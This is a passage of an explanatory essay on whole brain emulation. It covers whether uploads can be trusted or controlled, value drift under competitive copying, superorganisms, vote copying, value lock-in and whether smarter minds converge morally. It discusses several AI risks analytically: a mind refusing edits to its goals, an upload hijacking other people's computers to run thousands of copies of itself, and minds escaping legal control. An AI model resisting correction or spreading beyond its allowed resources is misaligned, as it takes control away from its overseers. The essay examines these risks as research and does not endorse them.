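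As the essay acknowledges, dictators are a biased sample, because people who seize power tend to be ruthless already. A project that chose its volunteers carefully might do better. But the essay is right that an accurate copy guarantees only one person's values, including that person's ambition and favouritism. The essay compares emulations with an ideal AI that wants nothing for itself, whereas Salamon compares them with an AI whose goals might be disastrous. A kind and well-tested upload could be much worse than the ideal AI but still much better than the one Salamon has in mind.

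If uploads can't be trusted on character alone, society could try to control them. Hanson has argued that it matters more for powerful minds to obey the law than to share our values. Chalmers doubts that the law would constrain a mind far more powerful than ours, and says the laws such a mind made might protect us no better than ours protect ants. *3. Uploading* would have a superintelligent AI enforce the law, so people would have to learn how to build a trustworthy AI first, and emulation could not be a way around that problem.

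One reader of the essay suggested editing and monitoring an uploaded human instead, since researchers would have full access to its brain and neuroscience already offers some understanding of how brains work. The reader admitted that this would mean enslaving and experimenting on a humanlike mind, but would accept it if human survival were at stake. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a general conflict between protecting people from AI systems and treating those systems well. The conflict is especially sharp for emulations, because the more closely one resembles a human, the stronger the case for trusting its motives and the harder it is to justify the controls. Salamon also warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman, so heavy editing would weaken the reason for trusting the emulation.

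### Would the research itself be dangerous?

Even people who would welcome a finished emulation may oppose trying to build one. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* says that a true human emulation would carry large risks, but that these would probably be worth taking because the danger from AI is already so great. It argues against the research because researchers would first learn how parts of the brain produce intelligence, and AI companies could use those discoveries long before anyone had emulated a complete human. It concludes that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would do harm, and that most projects would stop in that range.

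Neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI, but the author thinks this is only because brain emulation has made so little progress. Companies are interested in neuroscience; Flourish, for example, has about $500 million and is looking for the brain's "core algorithm". The author doubts that a project could keep its findings secret for the many years the work would take.

One commenter agreed about emulation as a whole but defended mapping the brain's wiring. The commenter argued that the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning process, which AI developers could exploit, but that a wiring map would add little to what smaller studies have shown about it. A map would be more useful for understanding the areas that produce innate drives such as loneliness and perhaps compassion. These areas contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and researchers carefully describe about ten a year,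 so describing them all would take centuries at the present rate. Learning how brains produce kindness could help people build kinder AI, even if no one ever uploads.

The essayist replied that a mapping project alone would be safer than a full emulation project, but doubted that it would help much with AI safety. The two positions are closer than they first appear. A map without the update rules is less useful to AI developers, but it is also not enough to make an emulation that can learn, so anyone who wants a working upload eventually has to study the update rules, which are the more dangerous part.

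Eckersley and Sandberg concluded in 2014 that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. That advantage has shrunk as computers have improved. They also thought the danger depended heavily on computer security. If computers were easy to hijack, one ambitious upload might run thousands of copies of itself on other people's machines, and publishing the emulation software would make this easier. Open research would be safer than secret research if owners could protect their computers.

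Another problem with the hope of using emulations to make AI safe is that AI will probably come first. Unless governments stopped AI development for years, the first emulations would wake up in a world that already had minds more capable than theirs. Another commenter on the net-harm essay argued that emulation would be the safest thing to fund under such a ban. The author answered that funding it would undermine the ban, because emulation research is a form of AI research.

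## What would change emulations' values over time?

The values of a population of uploads could change considerably even if each upload kept its original's values for life, because employers would copy some people a million times and others never. This would be a form of value drift, a change in what a mind or population ultimately wants that its earlier self did not choose or would not endorse. Competition and uploads' edits to themselves could also cause drift. But uploads might also be able to fix their values in place for a very long time, which no human society has managed. This is known as lock-in.

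### Wages in a world of copies

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out in detail how competition might affect emulations, or "ems", starting with their pay. Suppose a programmer's work is worth $100 an hour and her emulation costs $10 an hour to run. A second copy would earn $90 an hour more than it costs, so somebody will make one, and then more. The copies compete for the same jobs until an hour of programming pays little more than $10. Human workers can't drive pay down this quickly, because each new one takes about twenty years to raise.

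Hanson thinks this would take surprisingly few people. He expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful "tweaks" to an emulated brain. That cost would first have to drop a long way. The estimates given earlier put an hour of human-speed thought at about $8,000 on today's chips, and hardly anyone would be worth copying at that price.

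At subsistence wages, an upload that wants long evenings off can't afford the computer it runs on, so most jobs go to copies of whoever does them best and minds them least. Hanson expects most uploads to descend from about a thousand people and to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. "Spurs" would do much of the work. These are copies that start fresh, do a task lasting an hour or so, and then end or retire and run very slowly. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three because nobody has to pay for their rest, although the clan (all the copies of one person) loses whatever they learned. People who refused to make spurs would have fewer copies.

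In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes a hypothetical upload that spends every day on holiday. Each morning its employer makes 1,000 copies, puts them to work for a day and then deletes them. Each copy remembers a life of constant leisure, yet 99.9% of the minds running at any moment are at work.

### How fast selection works

A simple model shows how quickly a minority could take over. Suppose one lineage of uploads spends everything it earns on making more copies and doubles every month, which is roughly how fast Hanson expects the whole em economy to grow. Everyone else takes time off and grows by half every month. If the workaholics start with 1% of the population, then after n months:

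workaholics ÷ everyone else = (1/99) × (2/1.5)ⁿ

| Month | Workaholics' share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 8 | 9% |
| 16 | 50% |
| 24 | 91% |
| 32 | 99% |

The ratio of the other group to the leisurely group has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. It grows by a factor of 4/3 each month, so this takes log(9,801)/log(4/3), or about 32 months. Nobody in the model changes their mind or dies. By month 32 the leisurely group has grown about 430,000-fold, but it makes up only 1% of the population.

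How long the takeover takes depends on the growth rates. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), calls monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". Hanson bases it partly on how quickly machines could make more machines, but Caplan replies that zoning laws, scarce materials and other bottlenecks would slow growth. He would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. If the same growth took a year instead of a month, the takeover would take 32 years. If the workaholics still doubled every month but the leisurely group grew by 98% a month instead of 50%, it would take about 76 years.

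Governments could stop the takeover. A tax that removed a quarter of the workaholics' copies every month would cut their monthly growth from 100% to 50%, the same as everyone else's. But the workaholics might move to a country without the tax, so a single government would have trouble enforcing it.

The model also doesn't account for why a lineage grows. Its members might love work, or they might be saving for a thousand-year holiday. Both lineages would grow equally fast until the holiday began. Competition therefore favours minds that act as if they value growth, though some may ultimately want something else.

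### What ems would value

Hanson bases his predictions about ems' values on a theory of history. Foragers shared food and disapproved of bosses. Farming required people to stay put, obey, plan ahead and fight for their land, and farmers used religion and social pressure to make one another do these things. Industry then made people rich enough to resist that pressure, so rich countries have moved back towards forager values such as tolerance and leisure. Ems would have to work hard to exist, so he expects them to return to farmer values. They would care more about honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work, and less about sharing, travel and variety. Their attitudes to sex would stay closer to those of foragers.

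He also expects ems to resemble today's most productive workers, who he says tend to be married, religious, conscientious, agreeable and early risers. Most would be between 50 and a few hundred years old in subjective time. He expects them to prefer peace to excitement and to lie less, because people tend to change in these ways as they age.

The prediction about farmer values is shakier than the one about hard work. Although poor, ems would live in virtual luxury and never go hungry. If farmers' values came from fear of famine, disease and raiders, ems might never develop them. Caplan also disputes the link between wealth and liberal values. He says rich people are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. The prediction that ems would work hard doesn't depend on a theory of history, because people who won't work for low pay would seldom be copied.

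### Obedient workers or ambitious ones?

Caplan argues that Hanson misjudges which people employers would choose to copy. Hanson often reasons that because humans behave a certain way, copies of humans will too. But employers could pick from billions of people, and Caplan thinks they would choose the most "robot-like", humble workaholics with almost no personal life. Ordinary people would then be a poor guide to what emulations are like.

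*Introduction*, the opening of Hanson's book, compares emulations to Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state, who are focused but seldom humble. Whether ambitious or obedient emulations become more common probably depends on who controls the copying. A company that owned its emulations would want them to be obedient, while an emulation that owned itself and decided when to make copies would do better if it were ambitious. Ownership laws passed in the first few years could therefore shape the personality of the whole population.

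Ownership also affects whether employers would use pain to motivate emulations. Hanson argues that employers rarely use pain in advanced jobs today, so it must not work very well. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if their employers hurt them, but Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and fear motivated them powerfully. Hanson expects little slavery because emulations' wages would be close to the cost of their hardware, leaving an owner almost no profit. But an owner who wanted power over people might not care about profit.

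### Tweaks and the reward centre

Hanson expects engineers to make only small changes to emulations' minds, because brains are too complicated to redesign. Emulations might lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting, but not whole human capacities. Alexander thinks small changes could remove nearly everything except work. Stimulants already help people concentrate, and an emulation could get the same effect with little risk of addiction or bodily harm, so one whose mind wandered at work would get a higher dose.

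He worries even more about the reward centre, the brain circuits that make an activity feel worth repeating. An upload that controlled its own reward centre could make itself feel wonderful for doing nothing, and would probably stop supporting itself. An employer that controlled it could make finishing a spreadsheet feel better than falling in love. Competition would replace the idle uploads with ones that loved their work.

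The drug studies described earlier only weakly support this fear, because the changes they found were modest and no drug makes people want only to work. But engineers who could experiment on thousands of copies would probably find stronger methods.

### If AI does the work

Hanson assumed that AI would be less than halfway to human ability when the first emulations arrived, so emulations' labour would be in high demand. AI progress since 2016 has made that very unlikely. If an AI can do a job for $1 an hour and an emulation costs $10 an hour to run, nobody will copy the emulation for its work, however diligent it is.

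Competition would then favour different people. Uploads would run only if somebody wanted them for their own sake, so the population might consist of people with large savings and people supported by their families or a government. If rich uploads could copy themselves freely, those who most wanted to do so would soon outnumber the rest. Hanson's reasoning about selection would still apply, but selection probably would not produce the society of workaholics he describes.

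### Work without play

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asks whether competition between uploads could remove most of what makes life worth living. People devote a lot of effort to jokes, music, dancing, sport and conversation. Some of these habits may have evolved because they are hard-to-fake signs of ability, as wit is a sign of intelligence. An employer who had test results from a thousand copies of an upload wouldn't need such signs. If play no longer gave uploads an advantage, those that skipped it would have more time to earn money and copy themselves.

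In Bostrom's other scenario, uploads could stop being conscious. An upload might replace its own arithmetic with a calculator, then its memory, planning and negotiation with standard software, becoming more productive each time. Eventually there might be only a collection of programs trading services with one another, and nobody who feels anything. Chalmers's replacement argument doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to parts that do exactly the same job as the neurons they replace, and these programs would work differently.

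*Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, lists some reasons for doubt. Happiness might help people work, competition would favour people who enjoy their jobs, and uploads would avoid some common sources of misery, such as injury. But a commenter there argues that if pleasant surroundings were at all distracting, uploads who cared about them would lose out to uploads who didn't.

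The argument about play is stronger than the one about consciousness, because dancing takes time away from work, while nobody knows whether a mind could save any resources by not feeling. Bostrom presents both outcomes as possibilities, not forecasts. His main remedy is a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order, strong enough to control reproduction and subsidise ways of life that would otherwise die out.

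### Copies that act as one

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) argues that groups of copies could outcompete individuals. Most people would refuse to let an employer delete them and run a more useful copy on the same hardware. A group whose members accepted this, because they cared more about a shared goal than about their own survival, could always run whichever version was best at the current task. Shulman calls such a group a superorganism because its members relate to it much as worker bees do to a hive.

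Copies of one person don't automatically form a superorganism, because their goals can conflict. If a selfish man is copied, each copy wants to be rich himself, and the copies may end up suing each other. Copies of a woman who wants to cure malaria would all share that goal. Bostrom and Shulman say that copying minds with impersonal goals like hers produces a population with identical motives. Superorganisms would therefore tend to start from unusually selfless people or from people devoted to a cause, a nation or a religion.

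Copying also makes loyalty much easier to check. A superorganism could offer the same simulated bribe to 1,000 copies of a member. If none accepted, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of copies would take that bribe in that situation. If members gradually became less committed, the superorganism could delete them and start again from a saved copy that had passed the test, so its goal could last much longer than its members.

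Ordinary law would have trouble with such groups. The threat of prison or death does not deter someone who is happy to be deleted, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest courts might have to penalise the group's goals or the people who created it. A group spread across several countries could also survive a crackdown in any one of them. In war, it could accept enormous casualties as long as one copy survived.

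The same loyalty could help keep the peace. Rival powers could agree on one trustworthy person and staff a police force with copies of her, each checked in the same way. But a dictator could also staff a police force with copies of his most devoted follower.

### When votes can be copied

Copying could change a society's laws even faster than its average values. In a city of a million voters split 51% to 49%, the losing side would need only 20,001 new copies to win the next election. Shulman and Bostrom suggested, in the earlier discussion of moral status, that a creator might have to share one vote with all her copies. That would remove the advantage of making copies just for an election, but it raises the question of when a copy becomes a different person who deserves its own vote.

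In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, one reader responds to this problem by proposing one vote for each "citizen unit", which could be a single individual or a billion copies of the same person. Each unit would have to support all its members, but could govern itself however it liked. Another reader asks what happens to a copy that has changed so much that it wants to leave. A unit could gain votes by splitting up if copies were free to leave, but a dictatorial unit could trap its dissidents if they weren't. The first reader suggests a yearly quota for departures, tied to economic growth, and an equivalent of child protection services. This might work if someone could enforce it, but as a third reader says, almost any system works once a single power can enforce its laws everywhere.

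Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed, so that an em running at 1,000 times human speed would have as many votes as 1,000 ems running at human speed. In his economy, the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, so this would amount to one vote per unit of computing power, and people with more computers would have more votes.

### Why a mind might protect its goals

Selective copying and voting rules change the population, but an upload could also change itself. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that minds with clear goals would usually try not to change those goals. Bostrom later called this tendency "goal-content integrity".

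Suppose an upload wants only to save people from malaria, and expects to save 1,000 over the next century. Someone offers an edit that would make it care only about painting. After the edit, it would save 10 people and finish 5,000 paintings, and it would be delighted with that outcome. But the upload judges the offer by its present goal, which gives no weight to paintings, so it refuses.

If the person offering the edit also promised to pay for saving 2,000 other people, the upload should accept. It protects its goal only because keeping the goal usually helps to achieve it. Bostrom notes that a mind might also change its goals so that others can trust it as a partner, or because it cares directly about what kind of mind it is.

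### Why people might edit themselves anyway

Human goals are rarely this clear. A man may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes, or love his children and resent the time they take. If he became an upload, editing out one of these desires would serve another. Bostrom and Shulman point out that such edits could help people break addictions, keep promises and resist temptation, so many uploads would have good reasons to make them.

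One danger is that a change in values can remove the desire to undo it. Someone who edits herself to be completely loyal to a political party may no longer want to reverse the edit, even if the party turns out to be terrible. Bostrom and Shulman also worry about pressure from employers, churches and friends, and about factions whose members compete to prove their loyalty with ever more extreme edits.

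Another danger is that small edits add up. Suppose an upload finds that compassion distracts it from work, so it reduces its compassion by 5% every year. Each version compares itself with the one before and sees little difference. After 14 edits it has less than half its original compassion, and after 45 less than a tenth.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting a saved earlier self inspect such changes and veto them. In this example, last year's version would approve every edit, so the reviewer would have to be the original. But the original might not understand the world its successor lives in, and may veto improvements out of ignorance unless it spends years learning, which may change it too. A reasonable compromise would be to start a fresh copy of the original for each review and give it a few months to learn.

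### A change in what is worth wanting

Nicole Olson's chapter *The Values and Directions of Uploaded Minds* (2014) treats uploading itself as a tipping point in values. She expects whole classes of valuable objects to lose their value, new kinds of experience to gain value, and uploads to jump up the hierarchy of human motives. In Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, people attend first to food and safety, then to love and respect, and finally to fulfilling their potential. An upload has no use for a kitchen or a winter coat, so it might spend its time on friendship, art or senses that no human has.

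Whether this picture or Hanson's is more realistic depends largely on resources. An upload with a secure income could ignore food and shelter, but one that had to earn its next hour of computing would still have to worry about survival. Some of the changes Olson describes would also be deeper than others. Losing interest in kitchens wouldn't change a person's basic values, since she only wanted a kitchen in order to eat. Coming to value a new sense more than she values her friends would be a much deeper change.

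### Holding values still

Rulers have often wanted their values to last forever. They have failed partly because they die, their successors disagree, and later generations reinterpret their laws. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could remove these obstacles. They conclude that institutions run by such systems could pursue almost any values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Much of their argument also applies to emulations.

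A society could settle disputes about what its constitution means by storing the mind of someone who helped write it. It could start a fresh copy for each dispute, ask what the writers meant, and delete the copy afterwards, before its values had time to drift. This would work only if the values survived in storage.

The stored mind also has to stay exactly the same. If a mind takes up 2 petabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, about 16 billion bits would flip each year. To correct such errors, engineers could keep several copies, compare them once a year, and set each bit to the value it has in most copies.

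| Copies kept | Wrong bits added each year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 billion |
| 3 | 48,000 |
| 5 | 0.16, or one every six years |
| 7 | One every 1.8 million years |

This assumes that errors in different copies are independent. A fire or a hacker could damage every copy at once, so the copies would have to be far apart and well guarded. Real storage systems use codes that need less duplication.

Finally, somebody has to carry out the stored mind's wishes. This is the hardest part, because perfect storage is useless if a rival seizes the computers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect a dominant institution to succeed at this by using loyal AI staff, whom it could check against saved versions and replace if they changed. War with an outside power would remain a threat, as would questions the stored mind had never considered, because fresh copies might answer them differently depending on how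 someone presented the facts.

Many people might welcome some lock-in for their own safety. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if wars and revolutions kept their historical frequency but happened at digital speed, an ordinary human would live through an implausible number of them. If uploads ran 1,000 times faster than humans and had one revolution per subjective century, humans would see one every five weeks. At five times human speed, they would see one every 20 years.

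### Drift or lock-in?

Drift is more likely when many rival groups own computers, nobody limits copying, and uploads have to compete for the money to keep running. Under those conditions, a group that refuses profitable edits to protect its values may keep them but shrink to a tiny share of the population. Lock-in is more likely when one authority, or a stable alliance of several, controls the hardware and can check its staff against saved copies. Lock-in also requires that authority to agree on what it wants, since a council with conflicting goals might preserve its own membership for a million years without settling on a policy.

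Easy copying makes both value drift and lock-in more likely. It speeds up selection among emulations, but also lets an authority fill its police force with copies of one trusted mind. Drift could even lead to lock-in, if competition produced a superorganism powerful enough to suppress its rivals and keep its own goal forever.

A society could permanently fix a few rules, such as a ban on slavery and a guarantee that everyone has time to think, and let everything else change freely, including opinions about religion, work and art. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them. But waiting is also risky if competition continues. In the model above, the workaholics would have 9% of the votes if a vote on limiting copies were held in month 8. By month 24 they would have 91%, and could vote to keep the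 rules under which they had multiplied.

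## Would smarter minds reach the same moral beliefs?

Uploads might also change their values by thinking about them. If better thinking led every mind towards the same moral beliefs, posthuman minds could end up agreeing no matter how different their values were at first. Otherwise, greater intelligence might only make them better at getting what they already wanted.

Chalmers traces these two expectations to the philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. On a Humean view, a mind uses reason to work out how to achieve its goals but not to choose them, so a perfectly rational mind could want anything. On a Kantian view, some goals are more rational than others, and Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if more intelligent minds are also more rational, an intelligence explosion would also produce a "morality explosion".

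Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He points out that Kant may have meant a kind of rationality that includes morality, which a very intelligent mind could lack. A Kantian world would also disappoint anyone who hoped to pass on their own values, because smarter successors might reject those values as irrational. According to Uziel Awret's *Introduction* to a collection of replies to Chalmers, most AI researchers take the Humean side. The physicist Frank Tipler is a partial exception. He thinks superintelligent minds would have to be honest to do good science. But a mind that is honest in its scientific work could still be cruel.

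### Any goal at any level of intelligence

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the best-known modern version of the Humean view. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a mind pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A mind with these skills can look for the best way to cure malaria or to count the grains of sand on a beach, and it can search equally well whether or not the goal is worthwhile.

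The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs can motivate a mind by themselves, because a strong enough desire could outweigh those beliefs.

Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner. The philosopher Sharon Street shows how awkward his planning would be. Her version of the character, Hortense, books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and will cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her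 there. Some strange goals are therefore hard to combine with sensible planning, though others, such as a steady wish to count sand, are not.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls stories about superintelligences with absurd goals highly unrealistic, because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, however, is about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the EA Forum, criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then treating it as evidence that hostile minds are likely. The difference between possible and likely matters for uploads because they would inherit their first goals from people.

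### Three claims in one

The hope that smarter minds will be good combines three claims, and any one of them could be false while the others are true.

| Claim | If it is false, smarter minds might |
|---|---|
| Moral truths exist | Have no common answer to find |
| Intelligent enough minds would discover them | Stay mistaken, or go on disagreeing |
| Knowing a moral truth moves a mind to act on it | Agree about what is wrong and do it anyway |

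Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He imagines a superintelligent program whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. It could know that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, but to be safe it would also have to care about obeying them.

Philosophers who study the nature of morality are divided about these claims. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, as Dung reports in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, about 65% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. For internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements motivate the people who make them, the figure was 41%. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism,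 so the true share is probably lower.

Dung also argues that internalism is less reassuring than it sounds. Consider a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives good moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strict internalists would say that he isn't making genuine moral judgements, because genuine ones would motivate him, but describing him this way doesn't make him any less likely to steal. A superintelligence could likewise reason well about ethics without being motivated to act on its conclusions.

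### Can a general intelligence ignore ethics?

Müller and Cannon (2021) object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. These people imagine general intelligence like ours, only greater, when they say that a superintelligence would escape our control, but mere skill at reaching goals when they say that it could have any goal. A general intelligence can step back from what it is doing. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a mind that can realise it won't win at Go if someone turns it off would never realise that some things matter more than Go.

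Häggström replies that a highly intelligent mind that cares only about Go could consider the idea that some things matter more than Go and reject it. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs. To the Go-loving mind, the idea that some things matter more than Go is also false, in the only sense that is useful to it. The mind would also judge any new goal by its current one, as in Omohundro's argument about goal preservation. Häggström admits that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have this kind of fixed final goal, which his opponents might deny.

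The objection is much stronger for uploads than for the Go program. Müller and Cannon's main evidence is that humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Häggström attributes this to our confusion about what we want, and Dung suggests that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI but not in humans. Whatever the explanation, an accurate upload would do the same. Uploads could therefore change their final goals, though not necessarily all in the same direction.

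### The case for agreement

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, think reason favours one answer. They start from a puzzle that troubled the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, to whom it seemed rational both to do what was best for himself and to do what was best for everyone. He could find no way to choose between them.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer use evolution to decide between favouring ourselves and caring equally about everyone. Natural selection explains why we favour ourselves and our children, so we would feel this way whether or not we ought to. It less easily explains the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as our own, because anyone who acted on that belief would probably have left fewer descendants. They conclude that we reached this belief by reasoning. If so, a posthuman mind could reach it too, even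 after removing all its inherited instincts.

Guy Kahane's *Evolution and impartiality* (2014) argues that this strategy is self-defeating. Evolution also explains why we think suffering is bad, since animals that didn't mind injury would soon have died. If an evolutionary origin discredits a belief, we have to give up this one too. We might find some other way to justify it, but a similar argument might then justify loyalty to one's family.

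Sidgwick's puzzle might look different to an upload. Roger Crisp (2025) suggests that the case for self-interest weakens once we question the usual assumptions about personal identity. Someone who will be copied tomorrow, for instance, has trouble saying whose interests count as hers. But Crisp also thinks that disagreement among careful thinkers should make us more sceptical about ethics in general.

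Over the past few centuries, many societies have given up slavery, judicial torture and the exclusion of women from politics, and few have gone back for long. The philosopher Michael Huemer takes this as a sign that people gradually correct their biases and get closer to the moral truth. Hanson explains much of the same trend by rising wealth, and expects poor uploads to reverse it. If poor uploads kept their liberal values, that would be some evidence for Huemer's view.

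Dung mentions a more direct argument, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that very few of the 20th century's great scientists supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence that intelligence improves morals. Many leading scientists were Jewish or had close Jewish colleagues, so they had other reasons to oppose Hitler. Two winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis.

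### Petersen's argument from coherence

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues for agreement without relying on moral truths that are independent of what anyone wants. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most goals are too vague for anyone to specify in advance. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper.
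2. A mind with such a goal has to work out what the goal really is, by making its beliefs and desires fit together. People do this too. When Scrooge comes to prefer good company to money, he seems to have learned something about what is worth wanting.
3. Its plans must also fit those of its future selves, which will have to carry them out.
4. Minds that can be copied have no sharp boundary between a future self, a copy and a descendant. Looking backwards, there is no sharp boundary between a mind's own goals and those of the people who made it, or between their goals and other people's.
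5. The mind therefore ends up looking for a fit among everyone's goals, which is at least very close to ethical reasoning.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. His argument rests on six claims, five of them from Bostrom. If the claims were independent and equally likely, a 30% chance that all six are true would mean each has a probability of about 82%, so his estimate is compatible with thinking each claim is likely.

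Petersen makes an exception for minds with goals simple enough to specify completely, such as making a paperclip of one exact size and alloy. Human goals are never that simple, so the argument suits uploads better than the machines he had in mind. The last step of the argument is the weakest. An upload may treat its copy as itself because the two want the same things, but this gives it no reason to treat a rival the same way. A superorganism could cooperate perfectly with its own members and still be ruthless to everyone else. Petersen also acknowledges the philosopher Allan Gibbard's older objection that a tyrant could have perfectly coherent goals and want as much suffering as possible.

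### The case against

In 2006 Street posed a "Darwinian dilemma" for moral realists. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, and realists have to say how that influence relates to the moral truth. If there is no relation, evolution could have pushed us towards the right values only by an astonishing coincidence. If there is a relation, realists might say that our ancestors had more descendants because they could perceive moral truths. Street argues that moral truth adds nothing to this explanation, because parents who cared for their children left more descendants whether or not caring was objectively good.

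Street concludes that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of the valuer. If so, smarter minds would agree only if they started with similar attitudes. Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that if people had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. On Street's view, a superintelligent bee and a superintelligent human could both reason perfectly and never agree on whether killing a brother is wrong.

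A realist can answer that reason often goes beyond what evolution selected for. Our ancestors did not need calculus to survive, yet we have good reason to trust it. But mathematicians nearly always agree once they have checked a proof, while moral philosophers still disagree after centuries of argument. In the 2020 survey, consequentialism (judging acts by their results), deontology (judging them by duties and rights) and virtue ethics each had the support of roughly a third of philosophers.

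Some of this disagreement might disappear in minds with more time and memory. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) treat ethical theories as efficient strategies for minds with limited resources. The more beings such a mind considers, the less thoroughly it can work out the effects on each. A rule against lying, for example, saves a person from tracing the consequences of every lie. A mind that could trace them all might see no conflict between the rule and the reason for having it. More computing power would help less in settling whether happiness matters more than freedom.

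Agreement might not be good for humans. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that a mind that followed objective moral truths would do so whether or not humans liked the result. Häggström describes a case from Bostrom's 2014 book in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that accepted this would want to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best design for that. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which the superintelligence would leave the Milky Way to humans and use the other hundred billion galaxies to maximise pleasure.

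### Minds that begin as human

Uploads are more likely to agree about morality than minds in general because they would all start out similar. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different to us, but their brains had the same kinds of cells in much the same arrangement, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even if Street is right that there are no independent moral truths, two minds this similar might reach similar conclusions.

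Uploads might begin with some goodwill toward humans. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways intelligence could lead to kindness. A mind might benefit from being kind, have a lasting disposition to be kind, or value human welfare for its own sake. They doubt that any of these would be enough to make an AI kind unless its designers planned for it. An upload of a kind person would already have the disposition and the concern for others. It is less clear that the upload would still benefit from being kind, because a very powerful one would need little human help.

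Minds with slightly different values can make very different choices when their options are extreme. Suppose that one upload gives happiness 55% of the weight in its decisions and freedom 45%, and another does the reverse. They would agree about most ordinary choices, since curing a disease makes people both happier and freer. But posthuman technology could offer a choice between a world of blissful minds that decide nothing for themselves and a world of free minds that are often miserable. The first upload would choose the blissful world, and the second would choose the free one.

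### What would we want if we thought about it for longer?

Some writers have proposed giving a superintelligence the values that people would have after much more reflection. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this is what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish to be, and had spent longer growing up together. The AI would act only where these imagined wishes agreed. Yudkowsky used "spread" for cases in which a person's reflection could lead to many different conclusions, and wanted the AI to be cautious about them.

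In 2012 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a more precise version that relies on emulation. He would first define a particular person's brain mathematically, using detailed recordings of how it responds. He would then define a virtual environment where this emulated person has an unlimited computer. She could think for as long as she liked, study any subject and create other minds to help her. Eventually she would write down a goal for the AI to pursue. Nobody would have to run the emulation, because the AI could make good guesses about what she would write, much as a mathematician can know that an enormous number is even without writing it out.

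Both proposals avoid having to state the right values in advance, but their results could depend on the order in which people hear arguments. In a simple model of this effect, an upload's moral view is a number from 0 (only my family matters) to 100 (every conscious being matters equally), and two identical copies start at 50. Argument A supports a view of 75 and argument B a view of 25. Each argument moves a copy halfway from its current view to the argument's conclusion, but a copy dismisses any conclusion more than 30 points from its current view as absurd.

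| Stage | Copy that hears A first | Copy that hears B first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 |
| After one argument | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| After both | 62.5, having dismissed B | 37.5, having dismissed A |
| After hearing both many times | 75 | 25 |

The copies start with the same brain and hear the same arguments in a different order, yet they finish 50 points apart and each thinks the other's view absurd. If they took seriously any conclusion within 60 points of their own, the order would stop mattering in the long run, and both would move back and forth between about 42 and 58. In this model, agreement depends on open-mindedness. A smarter mind might be more open to unfamiliar conclusions, or it might be better at finding faults in arguments it dislikes.

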